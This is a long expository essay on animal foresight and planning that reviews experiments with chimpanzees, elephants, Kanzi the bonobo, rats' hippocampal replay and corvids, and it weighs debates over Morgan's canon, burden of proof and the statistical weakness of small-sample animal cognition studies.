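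Comparative psychologists have before mistaken poor performance on an awkward task for a missing ability. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, give the example of gibbons, which did worse than other apes when they had to pick up a stick to pull in food. Gibbons live mostly in trees, and their hands are badly shaped for lifting things off the ground. When experimenters presented a comparable problem at shoulder height, gibbons did as well as the other apes.

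Newer results suggest that some chimpanzees can pass the original test. Hope and colleagues describe unpublished work by Warren and colleagues in which four of 21 chimpanzees covered both exits on their first trial, and three did so on all 18 trials. If these results hold up, some chimpanzees can cover both exits as four-year-olds do, without going back to covering only one. Earlier studies used small samples and could easily have missed these chimpanzees.

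### Protecting food from a thief

In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), Engelmann, Völter and colleagues replaced catching with an action they had first made sure the animals could perform. They tested 15 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee had two pieces of food in front of it, on separate tilting platforms. A human competitor dropped a stone through a tube, and if the stone hit a platform that the chimpanzee wasn't holding steady, the food rolled out of reach.

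With a straight tube, the stone could hit only one platform, while with a forked tube it could hit either. The chimpanzees held both platforms in 73 percent of trials with the forked tube and 49 percent with the straight one. When they held only one platform under the straight tube, they kept both pieces of food 86 percent of the time, so they generally knew where the stone would land. When they held only one under the forked tube, they kept both pieces 47 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

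Redshaw and Suddendorf don't think this shows that the chimpanzees considered alternatives. The chimpanzees held the second platform about half the time even under the straight tube, when nothing threatened it. They may have held both platforms because both had food on them. An exit above each piece of food would draw attention to both pieces, and the chimpanzees would then protect both more often, without considering that the stone might go left or right. The original test had only one reward, so wanting two couldn't have helped.

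Engelmann and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that the chimpanzees had learned to hold as many platforms as there were exits. They thought this unlikely because the animals hadn't previously been rewarded for treating the tubes differently and didn't improve during the test. The chimpanzees also weren't more likely to hold both platforms after losing a piece of food in the previous trial.

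That last finding is weaker evidence against learning than it sounds, because the analysis tested for a change over trials across both tubes together. If the chimpanzees gradually learned to hold both platforms under the forked tube and only one under the straight tube, the two changes could have cancelled out. On the first trial, according to Redshaw and Suddendorf, eight chimpanzees held both platforms under the forked tube and seven did so under the straight one, and a clear difference between the tubes appeared only later.

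An earlier experiment by the same group is harder to explain by the number of exits. Engelmann and colleagues (2021) let chimpanzees pull ropes to reach two boxes, one of which contained food. The chimpanzees pulled both ropes more often when the boxes were opaque and they didn't know which held the food than when they knew. But the food was already in one of the boxes, so a chimpanzee could pull both ropes because it was unsure about the present, without considering two possible futures.

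Plugging one branch of the forked tube would help to separate the explanations. The experimenters could first use other tubes to teach chimpanzees that nothing passes a plug, and then plug the branch while the chimpanzees watch. There would still be two exits above two pieces of food, but the stone could reach only one platform. A chimpanzee whose attention follows the exits should keep holding both platforms, while one that works out where the stone can go should mostly hold the platform under the open branch.

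Researchers could use a plug with the children as well. Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that a child might cover both exits just by matching a hand to each hole. A child might also think "maybe left" and "maybe right" separately, without grasping that the reward can come from only one of them. That hardly matters for planning, because if thinking about each possibility leads the child to put a hand under each exit, the child has prepared for both.

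### One elephant out of twelve

In Thailand, Hope and colleagues gave the forked tube to 12 Asian elephants, which had to catch pieces of apple or sugar cane. With one trunk, an elephant could cover both exits only by putting the tip under one and bending the rest into a scoop under the other.

Eight of the 12 elephants covered both exits at least once, but only Nammei, a 16-year-old female, did so regularly. She first did it after 205 trials. From then on, she covered both exits in 89 of the 192 trials she did alone, including 28 in a row, and got the food 61.5 percent of the time. She probably learned by trial and error that this posture worked, because she would hardly have needed 205 trials if she had foreseen both outcomes from the start.

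The first time Nammei covered both exits seems to have been partly an accident. She usually stood with the tip of her trunk under the left exit and the trunk bent into a scoop, with no exit above the bend. In pair trials, a partner stood beside her, which may have pushed her towards the right exit. Once the tip of her trunk was there, the scoop lay under the left exit, so she didn't have to invent a new movement to cover both.

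The other elephants may have had little reason to cover both exits. Nammei caught the food in the scoop only 20 times out of 42, so even if the tip of her trunk had never missed, she would have caught the food about 74 percent of the time by covering both exits, compared with 50 percent by covering one. An elephant eats up to 250 kilograms of food a day, so a few extra bits of apple may not have been worth the effort. As the trials went on, the elephants switched between exits less. They could have worked out that both exits were equally good and settled for half the rewards, or they could have formed a habit.

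Hope and colleagues also tested the elephants in pairs, since two animals could each cover one exit. The pairs did so in 35 percent of trials, and one of the two got the food in 60.1 percent. That success rate is better than for one elephant covering a single exit, but the elephants had to compete for a piece of food too small to share. Nammei's partner often blocked her trunk when she tried to cover both exits herself.

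### Juice that isn't there

An animal preparing for two outcomes must represent at least one that will never happen. Until recently, nobody had shown in a controlled experiment that an ape could keep track of something that wasn't real. Bastos and Krupenye (2026) showed this in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*. They tested a 43-year-old ape who could understand a good deal of spoken English and answer questions by pointing.

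The experiments were based on pretend tea parties that psychologists held with children in the 1980s. First, an experimenter poured real juice into one of two cups and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He was right in all 18 trials. Then the experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, pretended to empty one of them back into the jug, and asked again.

Kanzi chose the cup that should still have contained pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials. Guessing would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time. He couldn't have been learning the answers from rewards, because he got none. Bastos told Science Friday (2026) that the experimenter just said "OK, Kanzi" after every choice and went on to the next trial.

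Kanzi might have believed that the cups really held juice. To check this, Bastos and Krupenye put a cup of real juice beside an empty cup, pretended to fill the empty one, and asked him which he wanted. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026) reports that he chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. Bastos and Krupenye then repeated the main test with a pretend grape and two transparent jars, and he was right in 31 of 45 trials.

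This control makes it unlikely that Kanzi usually mistook pretend juice for real juice, but it doesn't rule out that he was following the experimenter's movements. Over four decades with people, he must have seen many cups tipped out, and he could have learned that a cup someone has just emptied is the wrong answer to a question about juice. He would then point to the other cup without imagining anything in it. Longer sequences, in which the experimenter sometimes refills a cup after emptying it, would make such simple rules much less useful.

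If Kanzi imagined the juice, he pictured a situation that conflicted with what he saw, updated it when the experimenter "emptied" a cup, and mostly kept it separate from reality. Psychologists call this a secondary representation. It would count against Dummett's view that animals without language can't detach their thoughts from their present circumstances, though Kanzi's training makes him a less than ideal counterexample. It would also remove one reason to doubt that an ape could imagine tomorrow's visit to an apparatus, since that too requires thinking of something absent.

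But imagining tomorrow requires more than this. The experimenter acted out the pretend juice in front of Kanzi moments before asking about it, so Kanzi didn't have to think of it himself or place it in the future. He also had nothing to prepare. The philosopher Kristin Andrews told NPR, in WEMU's *An ape, a tea party* (2026), that holding alternatives in mind helps an individual try out scenarios before deciding. This is a good reason to expect imagination to help with planning, but nobody tested whether Kanzi used it that way. Bastos and Krupenye write only that their finding makes it more likely that such representations support apes' future-oriented behaviour, "whose underlying representations have not yet been established".

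Kanzi also only followed pretence that humans had started. The psychologist Paul Harris, quoted in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, thought it would be a big leap to compare him with two-year-olds, who routinely invent their own pretend situations. Observers have seen young female wild chimpanzees carry sticks like babies, but can't tell whether the chimpanzees are pretending.

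A single ape can't show how common this ability is. Kanzi's training with symbols may have created the ability, or it may have given him a way to express something that all bonobos can do. Bastos and Krupenye suggest that the capacity probably goes back to the common ancestor of humans and other apes, six to nine million years ago. Kanzi's success makes it more plausible that this ancestor had the potential to develop such an ability, but not that it ever imagined anything in the wild. Similarly, our ancestors had brains capable of learning to read long before anyone invented writing.

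Kanzi died in March 2025. The researchers hope to explore similar questions with apes that haven't had his training, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026). They will need a different way to test those apes, because apes don't usually point as people do, and one that fails to indicate where the juice is may just not have understood the question.

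## What brain recordings show about looking ahead

Kanzi could show what he had in mind by pointing to the pretend juice, but a raven carrying a stone can't. Neuroscientists can record an animal's brain activity before it acts, though, and sometimes work out which place the activity represents. Most of the relevant evidence comes from rats deciding where to go next.

### Reading a place from the hippocampus

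People need the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to remember events and imagine new ones. In rats, it contains many place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers can calculate where the rat is by recording dozens or hundreds of these cells together.

They first measure how fast each cell fires in each place while the rat explores. Later, they count each cell's spikes (electrical pulses) in a short window of time and work out how probable each place *x* is:

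P(*x* | spikes) ∝ P(*x*) × Π *f*ᵢ(*x*)^*n*ᵢ × exp(−*τ* Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*))

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is cell *i*'s usual firing rate at *x*, *n*ᵢ is its number of spikes, and *τ* is the length of the window. Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second by the door and twice a second by the wall, and another does the opposite. If the first fires twice in a tenth of a second and the other doesn't fire, the rat is 100 times (20²/2²) as likely to be by the door as by the wall, assuming both places were equally likely beforehand.

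Sometimes this calculation gives a location where the rat isn't. While a rat runs, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within one cycle, place cells can fire in the order of the places just ahead. When the rat rests or pauses, brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples often include a faster sequence that traces a whole path, forwards or backwards. Neuroscientists call this replay, although the path isn't always one the rat has taken.

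### The pause at a junction

Rats sometimes stop at a junction and look back and forth before choosing. In the 1930s, psychologists named this behaviour "vicarious trial and error" (Redish, 2016), implying that the rat was thinking about the future, but they had no way to check.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from part of the hippocampus while rats made choices in T-shaped mazes. While a rat was deciding, the place represented by its cells moved ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, later found activity that alternated between two upcoming paths about eight times a second, which is probably too fast for the cells to be just following the rat's gaze as it moves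 its head.

To choose between two paths by considering where each leads, a rat has to represent both, but it could do so without comparing them. *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* (Neuroscience News) reports that this alternation became stronger as rats approached the junction but didn't appear to control their choice directly. *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015) found a closer connection with behaviour, since theta sequences reached farther ahead when a rat was heading for a more distant goal.

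Replay seems to have a different role from these sequences. Papale, Zielinski and colleagues found that rats had fewer ripples at the reward site just after they paused and looked around at a junction. When ripples at the reward site became more frequent, the rats then paused less at the junction. Perhaps replay helps a rat decide what to do, so it has less to deliberate about next time.

### A route home before the rat sets off

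Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for replay that would reveal a rat's route in advance. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells. The chocolate alternated between an unpredictable well and a fixed one, called home, so a rat had to search for the first but could return to the second from memory. The researchers chose a new home well each day. For the first 19 trials of the day, every journey home began at a different well, so the rats couldn't repeat an earlier route.

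Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from as many as 250 neurons at once and found 2,028 sequences while the rats were still. The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and traced paths 40 centimetres to 2 metres long. Any burst of spikes makes some place look most probable, so the researchers scrambled which cell had fired or where its place field was. The scrambled data rarely produced paths like the real ones.

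When a rat was away from home, its sequences ended at home more often than at any other well. They also matched the route it was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. The rats didn't tend to face home at these moments, so the cells weren't merely representing whatever lay in front of the rat.

This comes close to planning as defined earlier, because the activity represents a future place and a way to reach it before the rat moves. But the recordings don't show that the rat took the route because of the sequence. The rat might already have chosen the route using another part of its brain, with the hippocampus only reflecting that choice.

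Activity that seems to represent a future destination may also represent only the route to it. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* describes rats that learned four routes, two of which led to the same goal. Their place cells fired differently for those two routes before the rats had left the start box. A researcher could therefore have predicted a rat's destination from cells that distinguished only routes. However, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that sequences in the three seconds before departure did distinguish upcoming destinations, so it is still unclear whether such activity represents destinations or only routes.

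### Past rewards or future choices?

Pfeiffer and Foster's rats were about to go home, but home was also where they had repeatedly found chocolate. A 2021 study by Gillespie and colleagues separated where a rat was going next from where it had been rewarded. They put four rats in a maze with eight arms, only one of which provided a large reward. After a rat had collected between 4 and 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time for replay.

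While the rats were searching for the new arm, about 20 percent of their replays of distant arms were of the one that had previously held the reward, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if they had replayed all eight arms equally. They kept replaying the old arm after they had found the new one and were visiting it reliably. They replayed the arm they were about to enter less than once per trial on average. This was only slightly more than chance, and some rats showed no clear effect. They also didn't replay the correct arm any less before choosing the wrong one.

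Gillespie and colleagues suggest that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed home because they had been rewarded there so often. Their own rats consistently replayed the current goal more than usual only after at least five rewards there. Frequent reward could well explain why home was so prominent in the earlier study, but it doesn't explain why, when those rats went elsewhere, the sequences matched that route too and represented home less.

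The rats also had different tasks. In the open arena, a rat had to work out a new route across the floor, while in the eight-arm maze it only had to remember which familiar arm to enter. Rats may use replay to plan a route when they need one and mostly replay past rewards when they don't. Other results are also mixed. *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, a review, describes rats in a maze with two choices. Once they were choosing correctly more than 85 percent of the time, their replay just before a choice represented the correct path more often than the incorrect one.

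Gillespie and colleagues think replay helps to store memories. Their rats replayed maze arms they hadn't visited recently more than ones they had just visited, as expected if replay protects memories that might fade. Replay would then help with future choices in general, including ones the rat isn't yet considering.

Another theory is that replay updates the values of actions. In the learning model described earlier, the value of food spreads back to earlier actions gradually, over repeated trials. If a rat replayed the path backwards from the food, the value could reach the start in a single replay, and the rat could later choose the path without looking ahead. Gillespie and colleagues doubt this explanation, because their rats stopped visiting an old arm within a few trials but kept replaying it for much longer.

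Neither theory rules out planning at other times. Loren Frank, who worked on the eight-arm study, told Lyon (2021) that he saw no sign that replay contributed to behaviour from one trial to the next, but that it might help update a map of important behaviours. A rat could consult that map when it plans, perhaps during the theta sequences that occur at junctions.

Replay can't be only a record of past journeys. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* describes rats that could see food in part of a maze they had never entered. While they rested, their cells fired in sequences that matched their later runs through it. The journal's reviewers noted that backward sequences were as common as forward ones, which is odd if the rats were imagining a walk to the food. A computer model in *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal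 Memory* shows how a brain could produce a new route without having stored it. In the model, the memory of a goal draws activity across an existing map towards that goal. The model can't show whether rats use such routes.

### Interrupting the sequences

To test whether rats use these sequences, researchers need to disrupt them. Some have used an electrical pulse to break up ripples as they begin. According to Pfeiffer and Foster, this work suggests that rats need ripples while awake for working memory, which keeps track of what has just happened, but not for remembering things that stay the same. But the pulse stops a ripple whatever path it represents, so a rat that makes mistakes afterwards may have lost a memory it needed, a plan, or both.

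*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals with the hippocampus switched off could still find a new way to a goal that stayed in the same place. Pfeiffer and Foster moved their goal daily, so their rats may have depended more on the hippocampus. Still, the result means we can't assume that a rat needs a hippocampal sequence every time it takes a new route.

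In a better test, researchers would read each sequence as it starts and interrupt only those heading for the goal. In other sessions, they would interrupt the same number of sequences heading elsewhere. If rats plan with these sequences, only interrupting the ones heading for the goal should send them the wrong way. Researchers did something similar with the Sokoban program when they altered its internal plans and saw its behaviour change.

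### Rats that moved without walking

Researchers can decode the activity of a rat's place cells quickly enough to act on the result. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues used this to test whether rats can control which places their cells represent (*Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, 2023).

Each rat first ran on a treadmill through a virtual arena to a series of visible goals, receiving a drink at each. After about 40 minutes, the researchers used the recordings to train a program that estimated the rat's location from its brain activity. They then disconnected the treadmill. After that, the rat could move through the arena only by producing the brain activity associated with other places. The program updated its estimate every tenth of a second.

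Three of the four rats succeeded. They took an average of 15.1 seconds to reach a goal, compared with 6.9 seconds when they reached it by running, although the interface added some of the delay. They usually kept running on the disconnected treadmill, but in 10 of 161 trials they stayed still and reached the goal anyway.

In a second task, the rats stayed in the middle of the arena and had to move an object to a goal and hold it there. They could keep up the brain activity representing a distant place for many seconds. The longest a rat did the task without moving the treadmill was 44 seconds. Their measured performance was just as good when the researchers removed the brief bursts that usually contain replay from the data and decoded it again, so this was a slower kind of activity.

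*Rats have an imagination, new research suggests* (2023), published by Janelia, the institute where the researchers worked, goes further than the experiment supports. The goal was always in view, and the rat wanted the drink at the time. It may have represented the place because it was attending to it, without imagining being there later. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* describes a separate experiment with no visible goal. Researchers chose a distant place and rewarded rats when their cells represented it, and the cells came to do so more often. Attention to a visible cue can't easily explain that result, but the rats could have learned which brain activity brought a reward. Both experiments show that rats can influence which distant places their brains represent, an ability that would be useful for many kinds of planning.

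### What to record in a spoon test

In *Time in mind*, Pendleton and Clayton (2026) connect rodent place-cell sequences with mental time travel and describe them as a mechanism for evaluating alternatives. The sequences might be such a mechanism, but in these studies they represent a few metres of floor that the rat is about to cross for a reward it already wants. Ravens, by contrast, saved a tool for 17 hours. Nobody has shown that the rat sequences represent tomorrow, or a need that the rat doesn't yet feel. Their short duration wouldn't prevent this, since a person can think of next summer in a second.

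The best brain recordings come from rodents, which also have some of the weakest behavioural evidence for planning. Kunčická and colleagues found no convincing test of future planning in rodents. They suggest that the tests may need too much training to rule out associative learning, and that impulsiveness may hide any foresight rodents have.

Behavioural evidence for planning is stronger in crows and their relatives, but the recordings from crows cover much shorter intervals. In a typical experiment, a crow sees a picture, waits briefly, and then has to pick it out from several. During the wait, some neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region often compared to the prefrontal cortex of mammals, fire differently depending on the picture. The crow is therefore keeping something in mind that it can't see. But the picture it has just seen is also the one it is about to choose, so the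 activity could reflect a memory of the picture, the goal of choosing it, or both.

The same ambiguity would affect recordings made during the New Caledonian crows' tool test, because the apparatus a crow had seen five minutes earlier was also the one it would meet next. Researchers could separate memory from anticipation by showing the crow the platform and then giving a signal, learned beforehand, that the feeding machine would come next. They would first have to identify the brain activity that goes with each apparatus. Then they would look for these patterns in the minutes before the tray appeared, because seeing the stone or hook could remind the crow of an apparatus.

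If brain activity linked to the feeding machine appeared during the wait and predicted that the crow would take the hook, the crow would probably be representing what was coming. If interrupting that activity made the crow choose badly, but interrupting activity linked to the platform did not, that would be strong evidence that the crow chose the hook because of what it expected.

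## Whether the standard of proof has been biased

Nobody has yet made such recordings during a tool test, so researchers still have to judge from behaviour whether a crow or an ape is planning. They disagree about how much evidence that judgement should require. Some think psychologists have held animals to an unfairly high standard, while others think psychologists too readily conclude that species with a reputation for intelligence can plan.

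### The charge of underestimation

In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance the possibility that humans and other animals share a mental trait. Anthropomorphism is the opposite mistake of seeing human traits in animals that lack them. Jacobs (2017), in *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids*, claims that fear of anthropomorphism has produced "biased principles and an uneven burden of proof". Osvath supervised his thesis, so Jacobs comes from the group whose claims about apes had already drawn heavy criticism.

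Tulving came close to anthropodenial when he denied that animals have foresight before anyone had run a suitable test, though he proposed the spoon test so that others could prove him wrong. Dummett's view that animals without language have only proto-thoughts is a clearer case of anthropodenial, because he reached it mainly by philosophical argument rather than by studying what animals do.

Prejudice against birds is better documented. Rössler and Auersperg write that the old names for the parts of a bird's brain implied that its forebrain had no equivalent of the structures that support complex thought in mammals. Experts corrected the names only early this century. In the late 1970s, when Irene Pepperberg began studying how grey parrots use words, one response to a grant proposal was "What have you been smoking?" Few people would have thought to test a raven for planning while they believed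 birds lacked the brain for it.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined another term, "anthropofabulation", for measuring animals against an idealised picture of human thought. Martin-Ordas's research on foresight provides a good example. She gave four- and five-year-olds and young adults a task that required two tools, based on a problem that wild chimpanzees face. The adults got the reward, and more five-year-olds than four-year-olds did. But children and adults had trouble selecting the two correct tools before they started using either. If an ape had gone back for the second tool only after using the first, a critic might well have said that it couldn't plan.

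Similarly, Davies and Clayton report that people sometimes fail the tests of episodic-like memory that researchers designed for animals, and that people who do well on one such test don't necessarily do well on another. An animal's failure on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that it can't remember events. Researchers should find out how people do on a test before deciding what an animal's score means, though human failures don't show that animals have foresight.

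Taking humans as the maximum also distorts expectations about which animals will do well. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* points out that this assumption would lead researchers to expect great apes, our closest relatives, to perform most like us and distantly related species to do badly. Several birds have since matched primates on tests of patience and causal reasoning.

Some tests suit an animal's body or habits poorly. The forked tube requires an ape to put a hand under each of two exits, which chimpanzees seldom did even when two rewards were certain to fall. Tests of patience have a similar problem. When food piled up in front of grey parrots, they waited only two or three seconds before eating. Griffin, the grey parrot that waited up to 15 minutes, was choosing between cups of tokens that stood for nuts. He chose to wait in most trials, even though the delays came in random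 order and he couldn't tell how long each would last. He seldom waited when he could have the better cup immediately. The tokens may have made waiting easier by keeping the nuts out of view. But Griffin was one bird with an unusual education, so the tokens may not explain the whole difference.

Critics have also made their criteria stricter after animals succeeded. They suggested that jays had a special adaptation for caching rather than a general ability to plan, so Kabadayi and Osvath tested ravens with stones and bottle caps. Critics then objected that the ravens had already used these objects to get food. When New Caledonian crows chose correctly among three tools, all of which they had used to get food, critics could still attribute the choice to a more elaborate kind of learning.

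Each new demand addressed a real weakness in the previous test, though the people running the experiments may feel that the standard keeps changing. Psychologists made the same demand of children when they offered them two tokens that had both worked before. Suddendorf, one of the most persistent critics, co-wrote *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, which concluded that the crows had planned, so some results could evidently satisfy him.

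### What Morgan's canon can justify

Researchers who prefer the lean explanation often cite Morgan's canon. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes four rules that go by this name. Suppose habit and planning could each explain what an orangutan did with a tool. The "prohibitive" canon forbids explaining the behaviour by thoughts at all. The "conservative" canon requires the researcher to conclude that it was habit. The "restraining" canon forbids concluding that the ape planned, but the researcher may still say that nobody knows. The "cautionary" canon is only a reminder that people have been fooled before, as they were by Clever Hans.

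Few researchers now defend the prohibitive rule, but the conservative one is common in print. Wasserman and Zentall wrote in 2006 that, without clear evidence of a more complex process, the canon "obliges us to assume that it has not" occurred. Fitzpatrick objects that the evidence fits both explanations, so it doesn't support this conclusion. If researchers should guard against wrongly crediting an animal with an ability, they should also guard against wrongly denying it one, and they can avoid both mistakes by staying neutral. He uses the term "armchair denialism" for accepting a lean explanation just because someone has thought of one.

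The objection is convincing against the conservative canon but less so against the restraining one, because a researcher who says "not yet shown" hasn't denied that animals plan. Still, the restraining canon requires researchers to rule out habit before accepting planning, but doesn't require the reverse. Fitzpatrick would replace it with a rule he calls evidentialism, under which researchers accept an explanation only if the evidence favours it over its rivals, regardless of which is more sophisticated.

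Most philosophers have considered Morgan's evolutionary argument for his canon hopeless. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think it works given his assumptions that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. They don't set out to defend the canon itself.

The assumption that higher faculties require lower ones can't support the canon alone. Suppose that 60 of 100 species that can form habits can also plan. Planning is then rarer than habit, yet a species picked at random from the 100 is more likely than not to have both. The assumption about advantage gives the canon more support. If habit is enough to get an orangutan its grapes, planning would gain it nothing extra there, so its success gives us no reason to think that planning evolved. But planning could have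 evolved because it helped orangutans with something else, such as finding fruit, and an orangutan that could plan might then use that ability to get grapes. To rule this out, we would have to know that habit was enough for everything orangutans do.

Other researchers defend the canon as a preference for simple explanations. Fitzpatrick replies that simplicity can mean several things. Habit is simpler than planning in that it involves a less sophisticated process, but a learning explanation may need more assumptions about an animal's past. For example, the associative explanation of the crows' choices depends on extra assumptions about what they learned in training, whereas crows that planned needed to know only which tool worked where.

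Simplicity can also mean fewer evolutionary changes. Fitzpatrick credits Elliott Sober and de Waal with the point that, if humans and apes behave alike, it may be simpler to suppose that one ability evolved in their common ancestor than that two evolved separately. This helps the case for planning in apes only if explaining their behaviour without planning requires a new mechanism. Associative learning is far older than apes, so an explanation based on it requires no new mechanism. Planning then needs to have evolved only once either way, in an ancestor of all great apes if apes plan, or later in the human line if they don't. For ravens, this kind of simplicity favours the sceptic, because planning would probably have had to evolve separately in ravens and humans.

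Sara Shettleworth, who suggested the compensatory caching hypothesis for jays, has a better argument for the canon. She argues that processes such as conditioning are known to be widespread, so they are more likely to explain a behavior than rarer, more sophisticated ones. Fitzpatrick answers that even standard conditioning may involve richer processing than traditional theories allow, and that a rare ability is less surprising in a close relative of a species that has it. But he agrees that background knowledge can make one explanation more probable before any experiment. For example, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thoughts.

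### How the starting point decides the verdict

Bayes' rule shows how much these starting assumptions matter. The odds that an animal plans, given new evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the animal plans than if it doesn't.

Suppose an ape that plans would pass a certain test 80 percent of the time and an ape that doesn't plan would pass it 20 percent of the time. A pass is then four times as likely if the ape plans. A sceptic who began by thinking there was a 5 percent chance that the ape plans, or odds of 1 to 19, ends with odds of 4 to 19, or about 17 percent. Someone who began at 50 percent ends with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. They disagree about whether the ape probably plans, even though they agree about everything in the experiment.

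| Passes on independent tests | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 46% | 94% |
| 3 | 77% | 98% |

The conservative canon amounts to starting with a low but unspecified probability that an animal is planning. More evidence brings people who start with different probabilities closer together, but only if the tests don't share a flaw. If an ape passes three tests because it likes the only tool that has ever brought it food, the second and third passes add almost nothing. And if a learned liking would produce a pass as often as planning would, as Lind's simulations suggest for some studies, a pass shouldn't change anyone's mind. So a better test can do more to settle the matter than an argument about where to start.

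Whether 17 percent is enough depends on what someone wants to do. If giving orangutans a place to keep tools overnight would greatly benefit apes that plan and would cost very little, a zoo should do it, even though it thinks its apes probably don't plan. Someone writing a textbook on the evolution of foresight needs much more certainty. If the textbook wrongly credited ravens with planning, biologists would look for the causes of a second origin that never happened, and if it wrongly denied planning to apes, they would look for its origin only in the human line, millions of years after it arose.

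Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, discuss the same choice in statistical terms. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. A limit of 1 percent or 0.1 percent would let through fewer false claims, but researchers would miss more real effects or have to run fewer studies. Farrar and colleagues think a stricter limit could do more harm than good in a field with so few animals, where researchers probably already miss many real effects. They suggest that each group instead justify its own standard from its resources, the importance of the question and the consequences of a wrong answer.

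The cost of a mistake can justify acting as though an animal plans, but it can't make planning any more likely.

### The charge of overinterpretation

Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, argues that the raven study "does not demonstrate planning in ravens". He wants experiments to explicitly test other explanations, and he wants interpretations without "unjustified anthropomorphic embellishment". Kabadayi and Osvath had written that ravens parallel great apes, but Hampton's title suggests that the parallel may lie in how people interpret the two groups. He notes that many people already believe corvids and apes are especially intelligent, which could lead them to see planning in a raven where they would see only training in a pigeon.

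Hampton is right about the experiment, because in each task only one kind of object had ever brought the ravens a reward. The experiment therefore leaves open whether ravens plan, but news reports were less careful. National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017) described ravens as "just as good as us" at planning tasks, although the published comparisons were with apes and, for first trials, four-year-old children.

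Scientific reviews can overstate findings too. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* mentions an alternative interpretation of the raven results but, in the same passage, says without qualification that scrub jays plan regardless of their current motivation. That claim rests largely on a few experiments from one laboratory.

The rewards of an academic career may encourage such overstatement. *Replication, bias, and meta-research in animal cognition research*, a doctoral thesis, suggests that the academic system may favour theoretical bias as well as unreliable findings. A claim that ravens plan attracts attention more easily than a claim that they pick up whatever has brought them rewards before. Sceptics can overstate their results for the same reason, as Stockholm University's press release about Lind's study did.

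The published record is less one-sided than these incentives might suggest. *Trialling Meta-Research in Comparative Cognition* (Farrar, Altschul and colleagues, 2020) examined 116 experiments on how animals understand the physical world, mostly involving tools, strings and traps. Depending on the definitions used, 44 to 59 percent of the papers claimed the animals had an ability, and 10 to 17 percent claimed they lacked one. The rest were inconclusive. In an earlier survey of psychology and psychiatry, about 90 percent of papers supported the hypothesis they tested, though the two surveys used different measures.

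Farrar and colleagues still found signs of publication bias, because suspiciously few results fell just short of significance. The people classifying the papers often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

The typical experiment in that survey had seven animals. *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, by Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, covers 28 meta-analytic papers on learning, memory and decision-making, where small samples are an even greater problem. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the size of an effect. Mizuno and colleagues used these estimates to calculate a typical study's power, which is its probability of detecting a real effect. The average was 17 percent, or 9 percent after they corrected for publication bias. After the same correction, 18 of the 31 combined effects that had been significant no longer were.

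With power that low, a significant result is weak evidence. If a study has a 9 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a significant result is only 1.8 times more likely if the effect is real than if it isn't. Someone who thought the effect had a 50 percent chance of being real should raise that to 64 percent, and someone who started at 5 percent should move to 9 percent.

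These figures are averages for other topics, and studies of foresight vary greatly in statistical strength. The ravens took the bottle cap almost every time, so the only dispute is over why they preferred it. The result of the jays' breakfast experiment could more easily be due to chance, because it comes from eight birds hiding food on a single evening.

Repeating that experiment with the same birds would not strengthen the evidence much, because the second evening would not be a first trial. But single trials give unreliable measurements. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton showed this by simulating an experiment in which seven rooks look longer at pictures of impossible events than at pictures of possible ones. When each bird had only one trial of each kind and the real difference was small, 32 percent of the simulated experiments wrongly showed the birds looking longer at the possible events.

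Repeating an experiment with new animals would help, but few laboratories can do it. Clayton's laboratory in Cambridge no longer keeps scrub jays, and in 2020 she and her colleagues knew of only one laboratory still publishing on caching in the species. They warn that many claims in the field may therefore be "practically unfalsifiable". Even if a barely significant result had measured the effect exactly right, an identical study would have only about a 50 percent chance of reaching significance again.

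Some animals took part in more than one of the studies described earlier, including the apes Dokana and Naong and the crows Saturn and Triton. The evidence therefore comes from even fewer animals than the number of experiments suggests.

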